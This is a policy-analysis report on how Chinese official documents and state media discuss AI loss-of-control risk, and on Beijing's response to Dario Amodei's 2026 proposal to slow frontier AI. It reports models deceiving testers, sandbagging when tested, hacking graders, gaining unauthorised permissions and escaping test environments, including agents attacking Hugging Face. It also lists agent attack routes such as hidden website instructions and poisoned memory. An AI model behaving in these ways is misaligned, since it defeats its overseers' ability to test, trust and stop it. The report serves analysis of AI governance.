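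According to Wen, version 2.0 also put more emphasis on AI's knock-on effects, including those on jobs and ethics, and set out basic principles for trustworthy AI. Loss of control was more prominent than before, but the document also covered many more concerns.

Official publicity was milder. In *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, an article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, Lin (2025) introduced the framework as a response to "unprecedented opportunities and growing risks". In April, Xi had called both the opportunities and the risks "unprecedented". One journalist's choice of adjective isn't policy, but this one described the risks less strongly than Xi had.

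### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

The second of Xi's four points to the World AI Conference was about risk. He said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that countries should ensure it is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Near the end, he also asked for better measures against loss of control. In April 2025, by contrast, he had not named any danger.

Xi's speech also covers all three of TC260's classes of AI risk. He asked his audience to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. The Chinese terms, *neisheng* (内生) and *yansheng* (衍生), are TC260's names for two of these classes. The secondary class includes the possibility that AI escapes human control. The third class is about using AI badly, which Xi covered when he called for preventing "abuses and malicious use". A Chinese regulator would recognise all three classes, but a foreign listener would hear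 a vague reference to various problems.

The official English also contains a hedge, referring to risks that AI "may trigger". Chinese writers who later repeated the phrase wrote of risks that AI triggers. Chinese often leaves out such a "may", so the translator probably added it.

Immediately after the sentence on human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching" national security. He proposed the same measures as in April 2025: laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

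In his later remark, Xi takes the speed of AI development as given and calls for safeguards to keep pace with it. He used *yue* (越), "the more", to say that the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve their measures against losing control of it. The official English version of the passage opens with AI "advancing at a staggering speed".

Xinhua published a commentary on this part of the speech two days later. Its reporters wrote that making AI trustworthy is meant to help it develop in a healthy, safe and orderly way, not to put shackles (枷锁) on it. They mentioned that AI out of control could turn against human welfare. But their examples of what would happen if people thought only of the technology's benefits were biased algorithms, "information cocoons" that trap people in a narrow view of the world, and abuse of personal data. None of these involves humans losing control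 of AI. A local official who knew the speech only from this commentary might not realise that Xi could have meant anything worse.

### Chen Yixin's six risks, 13 September 2026

The state security minister listed six dangers of AI in the magazine *China Cyberspace*, and loss of control isn't among them. JRJ's summary gives them in this order:

1. Political security. Hostile forces use faked recordings, AI-written posts and automated accounts to spread rumours, which "directly threatens" China's political security (直接威胁我政治安全).
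2. Cyberattack. AI finds software flaws and links them into attacks, so attackers need less skill and money.
3. Espionage. Foreign agencies collect Chinese data with AI, and careless users put sensitive material into foreign products. Chen adds that outsiders can take over devices through open-source agents such as one nicknamed "Lobster".
4. Technological monopoly, by which Chen means foreign restrictions on other countries' access to technology.
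5. Disruption of social governance. Opaque algorithms may magnify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible, and laws lag behind.
6. Changes in warfare. Chen cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, and says AI is moving from a supporting role to a key one.

Most of these involve hostile people or foreign governments. The fifth comes closest to a problem with AI itself, but Chen worries there about who is to blame for a machine's decision, not whether anyone could reverse it.

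The list supports the sceptics who think that *anquan* mainly means security for the Party, but less strongly than it seems to, because a minister in charge of catching spies will naturally focus on espionage. It would be more surprising if a science minister had left out loss of control.

Chen presents the list as part of an argument for development. In the translation in Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), the essay opens with Xi's guidance on AI, starting with AI's role as a strategic industry. Innovation is to be the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". Officials will therefore want as much innovation as possible, but only need enough security to meet the minimum.

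Chen calls for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks so that AI develops in a healthy and orderly way, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

### Framework 3.0: a warning in the preface

TC260 published its third framework the next day, and the preface describes a danger missing from Chen's list. The committee wrote that AI already shows "self-accelerating momentum" (自加速态势), as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It said people should be vigilant about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control.

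TC260 says self-acceleration has "already" appeared (已显现), but leaves open whether people will lose control of it. Version 2.0 had described a leap in intelligence only as a possibility, but by 2026 the committee was treating a process that could produce one as under way.

In the principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first task" (第一要务), but in the same sentence it asks people only to "actively study" shared guidelines for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks (灾难性风险).

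The first numbered principle has a similar balance. TC260 asks for tolerance towards AI research and use, with regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies can make and correct mistakes. It also calls for prompt but unspecified measures against risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development (人类生存发展). Human survival comes last, perhaps because the list runs from the smallest unit to the largest.

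### Three classes of risk

TC260 derives its three classes of risk from three ways of looking at AI. As information technology, AI has inherent risks, which are flaws that can lie in its models, algorithms, data, or the chips and software that run them. As a tool, it brings application risks, because people can use it badly or maliciously. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it has secondary effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. In this third class, the committee adds that AI might "even" (甚至) escape human control.

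TC260 puts loss of control in the third class and hedges it with "might even", but the first class includes much of what would lead to it. Under flaws in models, TC260 lists models that break rules to finish a task, gain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions.

The wording is close to that of the 2024 scenario, which treated AI acquiring outside resources by itself as a future possibility. The later version includes it in a list of technical defects, a few lines below invented facts. The committee describes only behaviour in that list and leaves out self-awareness. Of all the changes between the versions, this shift is the best evidence that the drafters were responding to what models had actually done.

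A box in the text describes the cases behind the entry, citing industry reports. Some models detected that they were being tested, deliberately performed worse and hid what they had done. In another case, a model exploited a weakness in its test environment to raise its score, broke out of the environment and attacked a real outside system. The committee concludes that such behaviour creates new problems for interrupting AI systems and for trusting the tests.

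TC260 names none of the models, though Chen had named two American ones the day before. TC260's last case resembles an incident in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. By leaving out all names, TC260 avoided suggesting that only foreign AI does this, but it also missed a chance to tell Chinese developers that one of their own models had done it.

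### Grading and agents

The third version puts more stress than earlier ones on grading risks by severity and matching the response to the grade, according to CNR. TC260 grades risks by the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use.

Suppose one company uses an AI agent to reorder office stationery, and another uses the same agent to balance the load on a provincial power grid. The agent is equally intelligent in both cases, but the grid is a far more dangerous setting, and the scale adds to the danger if the grid serves millions of people. The grid operator should therefore take much stronger precautions.

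This is sensible for products but fits less well with the framework's own examples, several of which happened during testing. A new model inside a laboratory has no customers and no setting, so two of the three criteria reveal little about it. The third, its level of intelligence, is hard to measure if models hide their abilities from testers, as the committee warns they may.

Agents get the most space of any subject in the appendices. The one on managing their risks fills nine pages of the Chinese text, against three for the one on grading. Agents also have their own section in the main catalogue, with four kinds of risk. An agent that books business trips could run into all of them:

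- Identity and permissions: a thief steals the agent's login, or the company gave it access to the payroll when it needed only the travel budget.
- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands a request, or hidden text on a hotel's website gives it a different goal.
- Tools: an add-on for comparing fares contains malicious code.
- Memory: someone plants a false bank account in the agent's stored notes, and it pays the wrong company for months.

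Most of these are familiar computer security problems in a new setting. CCTV News asked Wen why the committee had given agents and robots separate sections. Wen replied that in the internet age people carried their real-world behaviour into virtual space, whereas what agents do in virtual space now affects the physical world.

The framework's proposed measures are mostly tests and procedures. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write it, described three layers of checking: companies assess themselves, outside bodies verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks. Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data centre said regular professional testing urgently needed to catch up in three areas: contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

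TC260 also divides its technical measures unevenly, with about three pages on application risks and about one on secondary risks, the class that includes escape from human control. The page count exaggerates the neglect, because some of the measures against inherent flaws would also help with secondary risks. The imbalance probably also reflects how little anyone knows about controlling a system more capable than its operators.

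### *Qiushi* on human survival, November 2026

*Qiushi*'s essay of 16 November is titled, in translation, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance". The byline, Qing Yuan (青原), is a pen name and gives no post or institution. Party publications often use pen names for groups of writers, so the journal's editors, outside scholars or officials may have written the essay. Whoever wrote it, the editors of *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, approved it.

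In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan lists dangers that cross borders, such as faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The famous passage ends the list. Qing Yuan writes that, "more alarming" still, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that differ from what people expect. There might even be, the article warns, "major security risks that threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存的重大安全风险).

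Qing Yuan hedges the goals with "may" and the threat to survival with "might even", but it does not hedge the signs of escape, and the explosion has no hedge of its own. The passage also goes further than Framework 3.0 in explaining how disaster could happen. In its preface, TC260 asked whether the technology would outrun people, and Qing Yuan adds that the technology could be pursuing something people did not want.

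"Intelligence explosion" is probably the right translation, but it is disputable. The usual Chinese term is *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), which uses the word for a bomb going off. Qing Yuan wrote *baofa* (爆发), which describes a volcano erupting or an epidemic breaking out, and can also mean a sudden surge. The phrase could therefore be translated as "a surge in intelligence", which might refer only to the rapid progress of recent years, though the warning about human survival would remain. But a little earlier Qing Yuan describes advanced agents that keep evolving by themselves, with abilities that traditional assessments can't predict, which is close to what English writers mean by an intelligence explosion.

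Sheehan judged this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, but the idea was not new. TC260 had listed human survival among its concerns two months earlier, and the expert on the regulator's website had done so before that. Only the combination of a clear statement and a high-ranking publication was new. Xi outranks *Qiushi* but has never described the risk so starkly, and TC260 ranks far below the journal.

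*Qiushi*'s website published the passage again, word for word, on 27 November, when it reprinted the essay's account of the challenges under the name of one of its columns. The reprint left out the parts about existing shortcomings and remedies and linked to the original for those. The first publication came three days before Xi met Trump, so it could have been meant partly for the Americans. The reprint came a week after Trump had announced the "joint guardrails", when there was less to gain from publishing the passage. The reprint also makes an editorial accident very unlikely, although an editor looking for a short article could have reused the first third of a long one.

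The remedies are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to develop and share tools for spotting risks, tracing software flaws and detecting fakes. The essay says technology keeps outpacing governance and proposes using AI to speed governance up. It repeats almost all of Xi's July sentence on monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Qing Yuan also asks for reasonable room for industry to experiment, then calls for "uncrossable" red lines on safety but doesn't say what they should be.

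Qing Yuan advises countries to start cooperating on subjects of low sensitivity (低敏感), such as climate warning, public health monitoring, disaster relief and applications that improve people's lives, and then move on to harder ones. Qing Yuan reasons that rival blocs can't agree on everything soon and that small successes build trust. Qing Yuan also acknowledges the harder subjects, and blames poor relations between major powers for holding up work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

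If frontier models are already showing signs of escape, beginning with weather forecasts leaves the most urgent danger until last. Sharing storm warnings also wouldn't give the two sides much practice at the difficult part, which is checking each other's most advanced models without giving away secrets. The plan makes more sense if Qing Yuan thinks the threat to survival is still a long way off, but the essay doesn't give a date for it.

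### The seven texts compared

| Text | Strongest wording | Hedge | What stands beside it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, TC260, September 2024 | AI might compete with humans for control | "Cannot rule out" (不排除), and only in future | Flaws in AI systems and dangers in using them | Technical fixes, management and coordination |
| Politburo session, Xi, April 2025 | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" (前所未遇风险挑战) | None, but no danger named | Unprecedented opportunity, chips and self-reliance | Laws, monitoring, early warning, emergency response |
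| Framework 2.0, TC260, September 2025 | "Preventing loss of control" (防范失控) as a principle | A sudden leap in intelligence is only possible | Effects on jobs and ethics | Principles for trustworthy AI, assessments |
| Shanghai speech, Xi, July 2026 | "Always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) | "May trigger", in the English only | Opposition to overstretching national security | The same as in April 2025 |
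| Essay by Chen Yixin, state security minister, 13 September 2026 | Enemies using AI directly threaten political security (直接威胁我政治安全) | None, but loss of control is absent | Spies, American models, foreign restrictions | A system to prevent and control AI risks |
| Framework 3.0, TC260, 14 September 2026 | AI shows "self-accelerating momentum" (自加速态势) | Whether it will outrun people is left open | Innovation as the "first task" | Grading, testing, sandboxes, study of catastrophic risk |
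| Essay by Qing Yuan, *Qiushi*, 16 November 2026 | Risks that "threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存) | "May" and "might even" | Cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, the global AI divide | Safety tools, unspecified red lines, easy subjects first |

Apart from Chen's, the entries in the second column become steadily more alarming, while those in the last column barely change. Analysts who think the concern is real but capped would expect this. The view that the concern is real and growing explains the second column but not the last. Chen's essay is the best support for the view that the warnings serve political control. Framework 3.0 is the hardest text to reconcile with that view, because TC260 was writing for engineers when it discussed shutdown scripts and deceptive models.

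### No odds, no thresholds, no call to slow down

None of the seven texts gives a probability. Their wording ranges from "cannot rule out" to "might even", and either phrase could mean one chance in ten or one in a million. A government would have reason to accept a large economic loss to reduce the danger if it believed the first figure, but not the second. Any such number would be a guess, and officials have good reasons not to publish guesses about human extinction. But without even a rough idea of the odds, readers can't tell how much growth officials would give up for safety.

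The warnings also lack capability thresholds, which are specific abilities, such as a model copying itself to another computer without help, that would oblige a developer to add safeguards or stop. TC260 has most of the material needed to set them. Its catalogue includes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities and break out of test environments, and it reports that some already have. TC260 treats these as problems to detect and manage, but doesn't specify when a developer should stop. The "level of intelligence" in its grading system helps to decide how many precautions a user should take, not whether a laboratory should build the next model.

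None of the authors asks anyone to slow down either, though several worry about how fast AI is advancing. Xi wants control to improve faster as AI does, Qing Yuan wants governance to catch up, and TC260 describes its own approach as running alongside (随行伴跑) the technology. All three leave it to regulators to adjust. If AI is accelerating itself, as TC260 believes, regulators who are already behind will have to speed up more each year just to avoid falling further behind.

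## Does Beijing object to the risk or to those who raise it?

None of Beijing's official warnings includes a call to slow AI development. On 12 September 2026, the American executive Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a slowdown, and two others, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, soon endorsed the idea. Beijing responded mostly by discussing Amodei's motives and said little about whether AI was advancing too fast.

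### What Amodei proposed

AI's dangers were already in the news. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic, worried that AI could cause human extinction, according to Mok's *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). The post drew 172 million views.

Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet,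 a network of hijacked computers.

Two days later, the Chinese standards committee TC260 published much the same worries about the danger of AI as the American executive had. It wrote of AI's "self-accelerating momentum" and described a model that broke out of its test environment.

By "pacing", Amodei means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm they have done so. Training would continue. His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

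1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can, and work out how to verify compliance.

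Amodei accepted that global pacing would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted to keep China behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Amodei agrees with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the world. He argues that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take risks that American companies avoid and, if nothing went wrong, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead.

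To protect that lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), he also wanted it to crack down on smuggling, Chinese use of data centres abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs.

The chip restrictions help make the slowdown possible. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead. By Amodei's reasoning, they could spend up to six months on extra safety work without letting a Chinese laboratory overtake them. If tighter controls stretched the lead to a year, they could spend up to a year. An official in Beijing would notice that the extra six months came entirely from holding China back.

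### How Beijing replied

*Global Times* published its "Cold War playbook" editorial the day after the essay appeared. The newspaper accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI with "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026).

The editorial argued that excluding China from AI innovation would lead to more serious mistakes and a greater danger of losing control of AI worldwide. This turned Amodei's own worry against his plan, so the editors could have found the argument useful without believing it. But it would be an odd argument for a newspaper that wanted readers to think the danger was imaginary.

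*Global Times* followed up with a report quoting three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile, and objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while restricting its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI at a Shenzhen institute, argued that describing AI as a matter of national security and the future of civilisation benefits a company by making it "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

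China's commerce ministry may not have been responding to Amodei's essay. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that America was pursuing technological hegemony, but ABC News connects the ministry's comments to a separate dispute over distillation. A few days before the essay, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying, and the ministry had rejected the charge as groundless.

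The foreign ministry's answer was shorter and vaguer. On 14 September a Reuters journalist asked about both the executives' call to slow frontier development and Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. According to the ministry's English transcript, spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that everyone should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI" and that fear-mongering would hamper global governance. Guo did not say whether companies should slow down.

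The Chinese wording makes it harder to tell which half of the question Guo had in mind. Xinhua gives the key phrase as *sanbo gezhong weixie xushi* (散播各种威胁叙事), "spreading all kinds of threat narratives", which doesn't specify whether the supposed threat is AI or China. Xinhua's headline mentions "AI threat narratives", which could still mean either. CCTV News took Guo to be defending China. It described the question as one about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat to the United States, and left out the proposal to slow down. Its audience couldn't tell from this version that Guo was also responding to a warning about AI itself.

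Donald Trump was much harsher on the same day, calling the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, according to Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Beijing took the proposal as a plan to keep China behind, while Trump thought it would help China get ahead. Both could dislike it without holding any view about the probability of catastrophe.

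### Reasons to distrust Anthropic

Chinese suspicion of Anthropic had a basis in the company's own statements. In a May 2026 paper about keeping America ahead, Anthropic had called export controls on chips "incredibly successful" and argued that time to set the terms of the competition was limited. After Amodei's essay appeared, he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", as Shultz (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

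Americans also questioned Amodei's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf granted that the concern might be genuine, but objected to letting the industry police itself.

Some of the distrust came from Chinese engineers rather than officials. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post on 13 September that went viral. In the translation in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Liu imagines one future in which AI raises everyone's standard of living and another in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. Liu expects Anthropic to bring about the second if it stays ahead for good, and therefore wants the best models to be open and cheap. This is close to Beijing's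 argument about unequal access, but Liu also finds the race "cruel" and feels unable to leave it.

Anthropic would gain from tighter chip controls whether or not its models were becoming dangerous. This is a reason to check its evidence, but the company could still be right, and TC260's framework supports some of that evidence. The Chinese replies that discuss Amodei's motives do not address the evidence.

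His plan also faces a practical objection. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if America was also restricting China's access to advanced computing, according to ABC News. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues more broadly that talk of safety fails once people hear it as geopolitics. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and so encourage it to act while it still could.

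In the US, as in China, people who urge caution about AI can be accused of working for the other side. In May 2026 allies of the US tech industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars, according to Capelouto's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (2026). In *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, Rosen (2026) cited an OpenAI report on Chinese-linked influence operations and accused Beijing of interfering in the American debate over data centres.

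### Stigma, demonisation and overstretching national security

Chinese has several set terms for complaints about unfair treatment, including *wuminghua* (污名化), to stigmatise, and *yaomohua* (妖魔化), to demonise. Chinese diplomats usually use them to complain about how others treat China. In 2020, for example, the foreign ministry accused American politicians of stigmatising China by linking its name to the coronavirus.

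Guo used neither term in September 2026. Guo described harm to global governance and did not mention AI's reputation, so the reply is not an official statement of the stigma explanation, that officials limit their warnings because alarm would discredit AI development. That explanation has to be inferred from what officials do.

State media did complain about the reputation of Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) criticised the American congressman Brian Mast for casting the United States as AI's superhero and China as its supervillain. It also criticised Bessent for calling a Chinese lead in AI the "biggest risk", ahead of safety and job losses. The newspaper complained that American politicians had politicised AI, which is different from objecting to warnings that AI is dangerous.

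The phrase "overstretching national security" also concerns how other governments treat China. When Xi used it in Shanghai in July, he was complaining about their restrictions and did not suggest that safety engineers were exaggerating. Scholars apply the same reasoning to particular disputes. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American laboratories have presented as a "national security threat".

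A shorter form of the phrase, *fan anquanhua* (泛安全化), is more ambiguous. It means roughly "turning everything into a matter of *anquan*", and since *anquan* covers both safety and security, people could also use it to criticize excessive safety rules. Xi's version avoids this ambiguity by specifying national security. Critics could also apply the phrase to Beijing, which cited security when it told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's chips.

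### Four explanations for official restraint

The stigma explanation is plausible because the development-first policy depends on people being willing to use AI, both in China and in the developing countries that Beijing hopes will choose Chinese models.

Another explanation is that officials see foreign safety proposals as a means of containment. Chinese scholars had described American technology policy as containment long before Amodei's essay. Cai Cuihong and Wang Biye (2025) argue that Washington has adapted the methods of war, including attrition, denial and punishment, to widen its technological lead. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai, traces the pressure from the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei to reports that the second had considered banning Chinese models. To readers of this history, a new request to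 restrict chips looks like further containment, even when it comes with a warning about extinction.

Suspicion of America can coexist with concern about AI. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, an article on Chinese-American rivalry in AI, say that national security drives American policy, but they see considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, standards and preventing the spread of intelligent weapons. They recommend that the two countries work together more closely on risk research and manage their competition elsewhere.

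Officials may also fear public anxiety, especially about jobs. The State Council has told them to soften AI's effects on employment. Even people who build AI are anxious, as Liu Shengyu's post shows. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run models efficiently, and expected AI to match that work within six months to a year. Liu planned to stay employed as a "mecha pilot" who directs AI agents. A warning that AI could replace humanity would probably add to the anxiety of people who already expect to lose their work to it.

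Surveys suggest that most Chinese people are optimistic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling firm Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Most respondents in the 2024 survey of Tsinghua and Peking University students were optimistic too, though they are even less typical. These results could mean that officials have little public fear to worry about, or that they have a favourable mood they don't want to spoil. People can also like using chatbots and still fear losing their jobs to them, and the general question in each survey doesn't separate the two attitudes.

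The last explanation is that officials may mention catastrophe because it is possible, but think it too unlikely to justify much expense. The state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control medium-to-low priority reasoned this way. Officials may also think that good management will keep the risk small. Amodei makes a similar point about developers in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that AI has no fixed probability of disaster and that the risks depend on the choices of its builders and of the societies that govern it. An official who agreed with this and trusted China's regulators might conclude that only others needed to slow down.

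The explanations lead to different expectations about what officials will resist and what they will allow.

| Explanation | What officials should resist | What they should allow |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | Vivid talk of AI catastrophe, whoever it comes from | Technical lists of faults that few people read |
| Containment | Warnings used to justify restrictions on China | The same warnings without the restrictions |
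| Public anxiety | Frightening stories in the mass media, especially about jobs | Warnings in specialist publications |
| Doubt | Costly precautions | Warnings of any kind, if the remedies are cheap |

### Testing the explanations

The *Global Times* report of 10 September counts against the stigma and public-anxiety explanations. Its opening, which Cowhig translated, relays a story from the American news site Axios about three Anthropic researchers who had warned that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within this decade. The headline called their statement a "doomsday warning". The newspaper noted that they did not consider the threat imminent, and the translated opening does not mock them or question their motives. Guangming Online, the website of another Party-run newspaper, then carried the report on its own media account. Editors with orders to keep AI alarm away from ordinary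 readers would probably not have spread this story.

*People's Daily* had gone further in January, when its opinion section published a conversation between Peng and Zeng about superintelligence. It ran under a headline about why the world was paying attention to the subject, and a Chinese scientist recommended slowing down a little. If the stigma explanation were right, we would expect the Party's main newspaper to avoid superintelligence, or at least to treat it as a foreign obsession.

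A narrower version of the stigma explanation is still possible. Officials may tolerate alarm about AI in general, or about American companies, but not about Chinese products that the government wants people to adopt. A story about Anthropic's frightened employees makes an American company look reckless and need not discourage anyone in China from using DeepSeek. TC260 left out Kimi K3's name when it described misbehaving models, which would also fit this explanation. But it left out the names of American models too, so it may have just wanted to avoid embarrassing any company.

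The evidence for censorship is even weaker. In the post about the two futures, Liu Shengyu called the better one communism, then stopped describing it, explaining that the post might not get past the censors otherwise. The remark shows that Liu, a Chinese engineer, was cautious about writing on politics. It is little evidence that warnings about AI are censored, since Liu went on to discuss the technology's dangers at length.

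Opposition to containing China better explains the change in *Global Times*'s coverage. On 10 September the newspaper relayed a warning from Anthropic's researchers, and three days later it attacked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hostility to Anthropic alone can't explain the difference, because both warnings came from the company. Amodei's essay proposed restricting China, but the opening of the 10 September report contained no such proposal.

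Several other things had also changed. Amodei runs Anthropic, and he proposed a slowdown instead of only describing a danger. The later article was also an editorial, and editorials are supposed to take sides. A commentary on Fudan University's website discussed an earlier Anthropic proposal, from June 2026, for leading laboratories to slow or pause the training of frontier models. The commentator explained Anthropic's reasons neutrally, including its finding that the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling about every four months. So a call to slow down, even from Anthropic, did not automatically provoke an attack. But a university commentator has more freedom than a ministry and less reason to defend China's honour.

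TC260 released Framework 3.0 on the day of Guo's reply, but it could not have written the document in response to an essay published two days earlier. A standards committee needs months to write such a document, and TC260 had released version 2.0 at the same time of year, during Cybersecurity Week. The release does show that the foreign ministry's dislike of "threat narratives" hadn't stopped a Chinese regulator from preparing its own account of AI threats, including catastrophic risks. All four explanations are consistent with a technical document that proposes inexpensive remedies, so the framework doesn't help much in choosing between them.

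*Qiushi*'s November essay is harder to reconcile with a fear of stigma. The journal is the Party's most authoritative, and its editors published the phrase "threaten human survival" twice. The essay also counts against strong doubt about the risk, since a writer who thought catastrophe almost impossible would have had little reason to make it the climax of a list of dangers. It is still consistent with milder doubt, because Qing Yuan gave no date for the threat and advised countries to start with easier subjects.

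In these cases, suspicion of containment best explains which warnings Beijing attacks. Chinese editors and officials have tolerated warnings of extinction and published their own in *Qiushi*, but they reacted angrily when a foreign rival combined one with demands for chip restrictions. That suspicion doesn't explain why TC260's remedies are mild, since no American prevents it from proposing limits on Chinese laboratories. Doubt about the danger and reluctance to accept the downsides of restraint explain this better than resentment of foreigners does.

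None of this is proof. There are only half a dozen cases, from different institutions with different jobs, and two concern the same week in September. The cases also attracted attention, so they may not represent the many articles about AI that Chinese editors publish or reject. Most are public texts, and officials who feared stigma might say so only in private instructions. More than one explanation may be true, since diplomats may worry about containment while labour officials worry about jobs.

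A fairer test would be a foreign proposal that slowed American and Chinese laboratories equally and relaxed the chip controls. If Beijing welcomed it, that would suggest the restrictions had been the main obstacle. If Beijing still complained of fear-mongering, the containment explanation would look much weaker.

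## Do the warnings bind Chinese AI developers?

TC260's frameworks are voluntary, so it cannot make Chinese laboratories act on the dangers it describes. Developers do face binding rules, some of them strict, but these mostly cover model outputs, infringement of others' rights and protection against hackers. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) found that catastrophic risk had entered Chinese policy through non-binding documents rather than regulation.

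| Measure | Legal force | What a developer must do | Who checks | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Register a public service and pass a security assessment before launch | The CAC | Mainly content and personal rights |
| Labelling rules, 2025 | Binding | Mark AI-generated content | The CAC, with help from online platforms | Deception |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended 2025 | Binding | Nothing new | No new check on AI developers | Mainly cyber risk |
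| Ethics review measures, 2026 | Binding | Set up a committee to review AI projects | The company's own committee | Research ethics |
| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Plan for government | Nothing directly | Government at each level | AI incidents, undefined |
| Guidelines on AI agents, 2026 | Policy guidance | File and test agents in sensitive sectors, assess itself elsewhere | Regulators in sensitive sectors | Mainly cyber risk and misuse, with some loss of control |
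| Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing | Nobody | All kinds, including catastrophic risk |

### What the binding rules require

The most important binding rules are the CAC's Interim Measures of 2023. A company whose public AI service could influence opinion or mobilise people must register the model and pass a security assessment before launch. It must show that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights and is adequately transparent and reliable.

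The 2025 standard that lists the 31 risks sets out two steps for passing. The company first prepares documents showing that its training data and annotation followed the rules, along with a plan for monitoring the model in use. It then tests the model against the 31 risks, and some of the tests have numerical pass marks. It can run the tests itself or, according to The Straits Times, commission an outside assessor. The standard is officially "recommended", but Zhang and colleagues describe both steps as compulsory for a company that wants to offer a model to the public.

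This gives the CAC real power over developers, since it can keep a service off the market. But the 31 risks concern content, discrimination, unfair business practices, individual rights and reliability. A model could pass every test and still be able to help a terrorist grow a dangerous virus. And because the rules apply when a company launches a public service, they do little about a model that escapes during testing.

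The labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible labels on AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. These labels make fake videos easier to spot, but they don't prevent catastrophic harms such as a model attacking a power grid.

The legislature added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with new language on risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, called the change mainly a policy signal and found no new binding obligations for AI developers in it.

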